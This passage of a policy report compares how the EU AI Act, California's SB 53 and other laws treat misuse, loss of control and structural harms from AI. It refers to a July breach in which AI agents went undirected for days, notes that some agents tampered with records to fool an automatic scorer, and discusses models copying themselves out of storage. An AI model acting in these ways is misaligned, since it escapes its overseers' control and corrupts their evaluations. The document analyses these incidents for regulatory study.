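CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must judge how likely and severe each risk is, and keep adding safeguards until that risk is acceptable.

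Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The July breach did not meet the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, but it comes closer to the code's definition because nobody was reliably directing the agents for several days.

The code calls on developers to examine a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the conditions around it. The tendencies include misalignment, "lawlessness" and collusion with other models. The conditions include how many malicious people might use the model and how motivated they are. Developers therefore assess misuse and misalignment in one process without having to treat them as the same problem.

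Some safeguards address both kinds of harm. The code uses one term for the removal of a model's files from secure storage, whether a thief takes them or the model copies itself out. It also lists AI models alongside disgruntled employees as possible "insider threats". Encrypting the files and tightly restricting access to them would make either harder.

Structural harm gets much less attention. Job loss is not one of the four core risks, and economic security appears only in a longer list of examples that developers use when they look for further risks. Early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights among the core risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the drafters later moved them to a secondary category because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know all the ways people will use it. The drafters thought the companies that build products on the model should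 be responsible instead.

Ordinary fraud mostly falls outside the core list too. Harmful manipulation, as the code defines it, targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A single call that uses a son's cloned voice to defraud his mother doesn't fit that definition, so it remains a matter for the police and her bank.

### Rules for particular uses

The rest of the AI Act mostly regulates what people do with AI. In July 2026 a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these rules and added others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current timetable.

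| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and some manipulative techniques |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those developers, and duties to disclose deepfakes and chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August |
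| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

The amendments therefore delayed the rules on hiring software just as enforcement against the developers of powerful models was beginning. The stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up their enforcement authorities. Neither is evidence that concern about superintelligence drew attention away from present harms.

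The delay added 16 months for recruitment systems, but it will last much longer for some people. The high-risk rules generally don't cover a system that goes on sale before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly, so they might not protect an applicant whom such a system unfairly rejects in 2029. Even in full force, the rules would help applicants get fair decisions about jobs but wouldn't affect how many jobs there are.

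The newest rules are in the EU's AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

This is misuse, since somebody chooses to make the picture, but the ban also applies to the company that supplies the software. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a supplier breaks the law if the product's purpose is to make such images. A supplier also breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without major changes to the system. A general image generator is not illegal merely because it could make such a picture.

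This approach holds companies responsible for some of what users do, but not all of it. It also applies regardless of how advanced the system is, which matters because a cheap app can do this kind of harm.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum for failing to mark synthetic content is €15 million or 3%, which suggests that legislators consider it a less serious offence.

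### Whether the Act covers a laboratory test

The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office made the first formal requests to developers for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

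In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised this possibility over particular incidents before. But a recall suits a product that customers already have, and OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the July attack.

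It is also unclear whether the Act applied at all. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the July breach. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the European market.

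On the official's reading, the law starts to apply only after the developer's safeguards have failed. That may be tolerable when an agent steals some data and its developer can still stop it, but it would be too late for a system that nobody could bring back under control. The code goes further than the exemption suggests, because companies that sign it promise to report serious incidents from a model's entire life, including before its release.

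The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But both periods begin only when the company learns that its model was involved, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The effectiveness of a duty to report therefore depends on how well companies monitor their own systems.

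Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, includes both misuse and loss of control in its definition of *catastrophic risk*. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

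According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
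- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The weapons case is usually misuse, and the evasion case is loss of control. The middle case could be either. A criminal might launch an agent to steal without supervision, or an agent deployed to sell shoes might start stealing. The harm counts under the law either way, without proof of which happened.

The threshold excludes most of the harm people already suffer. Even if a single crime had caused all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, the total would have been too small to meet it.

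The July breach may also fall outside the law's duty to report. One kind of reportable incident is loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with records, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, so it is arguable whether their actions meet this definition.

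SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must normally send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the use of models they haven't released to customers.

### Deepfakes and dismissals

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025. Laws on deepfakes usually work quite differently. For example, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum for computing power or the number of victims.

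Deepfake laws can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects websites and the other on free-speech grounds. A rule requiring developers to report an escaped AI agent restricts citizens' speech much less.

Dismissal by software is a third harm that lawmakers have tried to prevent. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025, SB 7, that would have stopped employers from relying only on an automated system to dismiss or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make the decision when a delivery or taxi platform ends someone's work.

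A rule like this can catch a mistake, such as a driver losing his account because the software confused him with someone else. It won't save a job that the employer no longer needs, because the manager can agree with the software. It also doesn't help young people whom employers never hire.

Colorado has retreated from stricter rules on particular uses of AI. Its 2024 AI Act regulated systems that make important decisions about people, including those about jobs. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. A privacy group said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

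### Two changes of scope in 2025

Institutions also decide which harms to group together. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) grouped misuse, loss of control and societal harms as risks of the most advanced AI. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

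The change mainly excluded some harms that arise without a criminal or a disobedient system, such as a lender's software treating one group of applicants worse than another. The institute still studies present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse, through a new team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It also still studies disobedient systems under the "security" name, and its 2026 tests counted actions that AI agents took without permission.

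In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. The framework had tracked persuasion since 2023, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

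That makes sense if persuasion is dangerous only when a malicious customer uses it. This approach worked after release, for example, when OpenAI removed the Iranian operatives who invented journalists. But usage rules don't measure how persuasive a new model is. The British persuasion experiments are one reason to keep measuring that, and another is that a misaligned system could use the same skill.

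The European code still treats harmful manipulation as a core risk and requires signatories to assess it, so OpenAI took on that duty by signing. California's SB 53 does not mention persuasion in its definition of catastrophic risk. This different treatment of the same ability suggests that the lists of risks reflect judgements about severity and responsibility as well as facts about causes.

### Prohibition, slowing and self-regulation

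None of these laws prohibits building a superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for such a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

The second condition would still apply even if researchers solved alignment. Someone could sign because she feared a misaligned system, an obedient one controlled by a tyrant, or mass unemployment. A successful ban would address all three by preventing the system that could cause them.

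A ban on superintelligence would do nothing about voice-cloning fraud or fake political advertisements, because today's systems can already produce both. Lawmakers would also have to define superintelligence before it existed. They could use computing power as a rough substitute, as SB 53 does, but a training method that needs less computing power might produce a more dangerous system below the threshold.

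*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, concerns the speed of development rather than a permanent end to it. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time. Suppose researchers need six years to find a reliable method of alignment, and developers would otherwise build a superintelligence in four. Halving the developers' speed would give researchers eight years. The slowdown would help less if researchers could find the method only by studying more capable systems, because those systems would also arrive later.

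Slower development could also make job loss easier to bear. If AI eliminated 30% of the jobs in an occupation over ten years, and 3% of the original workers retired each year, retirement could cover the whole reduction. If the same cut took three years, only 9% of the workers would have retired, so another 21% would have to leave. School-leavers would find fewer openings in either case.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to regulate themselves. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that he called it an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help with any harm that starts inside a company, for example through careless testing or poor security. The accord does not bind criminals who use other companies' models, or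 employers who replace their staff.

The European code calls for a similar arrangement, with a committee to oversee risk and staff to check how well the company manages it. The main difference is that the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, while nobody can take a company to court for breaking the accord.

Congress may go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. The new version would require companies to disclose their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, and to have that use audited. Lawmakers would need this information to know when slowing AI development was urgent, though the requirements themselves would not slow it.

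Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither that power nor a recall would have prevented the July breach.

### One law or several

The case for joint legislation is strongest where one event can involve several causes. If a criminal's AI agent went beyond his orders and shut down a hospital, the police might treat the shutdown as an AI malfunction while an AI regulator treated it as a crime. A single reporting system would make it less likely that each left the case to the other. The World Internet Conference recommends shared evaluation, verification and incident reporting for a similar reason. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

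Laws that address both kinds of harm may also attract more support. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, a child-protection plan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. The child-protection requirement failed too, which illustrates the risk of combining the two in one bill.

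One argument for separate laws is that different people have to act. A bank can delay a payment, an employment ministry can pay for retraining, and a developer can test a model before release. A computing threshold that works for regulating model developers would exempt nearly every maker of nudification apps. The safeguards also differ in timing. The World Internet Conference recommends quick containment for frequent harms, long-term monitoring for gradual ones, and tests and shutdown plans before deployment for harms that might be irreversible.

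Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, thinks states should handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national approach because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group that criticised Colorado's new law, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

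Whether one government or many should make the rules is a separate question from whether one law should cover every harm. Congress could pass separate laws on fraud and loss of control, and a state could cover both in one law. The FRONTIER Act divides authority partly by who is regulated. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would let them regulate the businesses and people who use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision would also preserve more protective state laws.

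Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. A more modest approach would share only the parts that work whatever caused the harm, such as a reporting office and a pool of independent testers. Payment checks could stay in banking law and retraining in employment law. If a court struck down a rule on election deepfakes, developers would still have to report an escaped agent.
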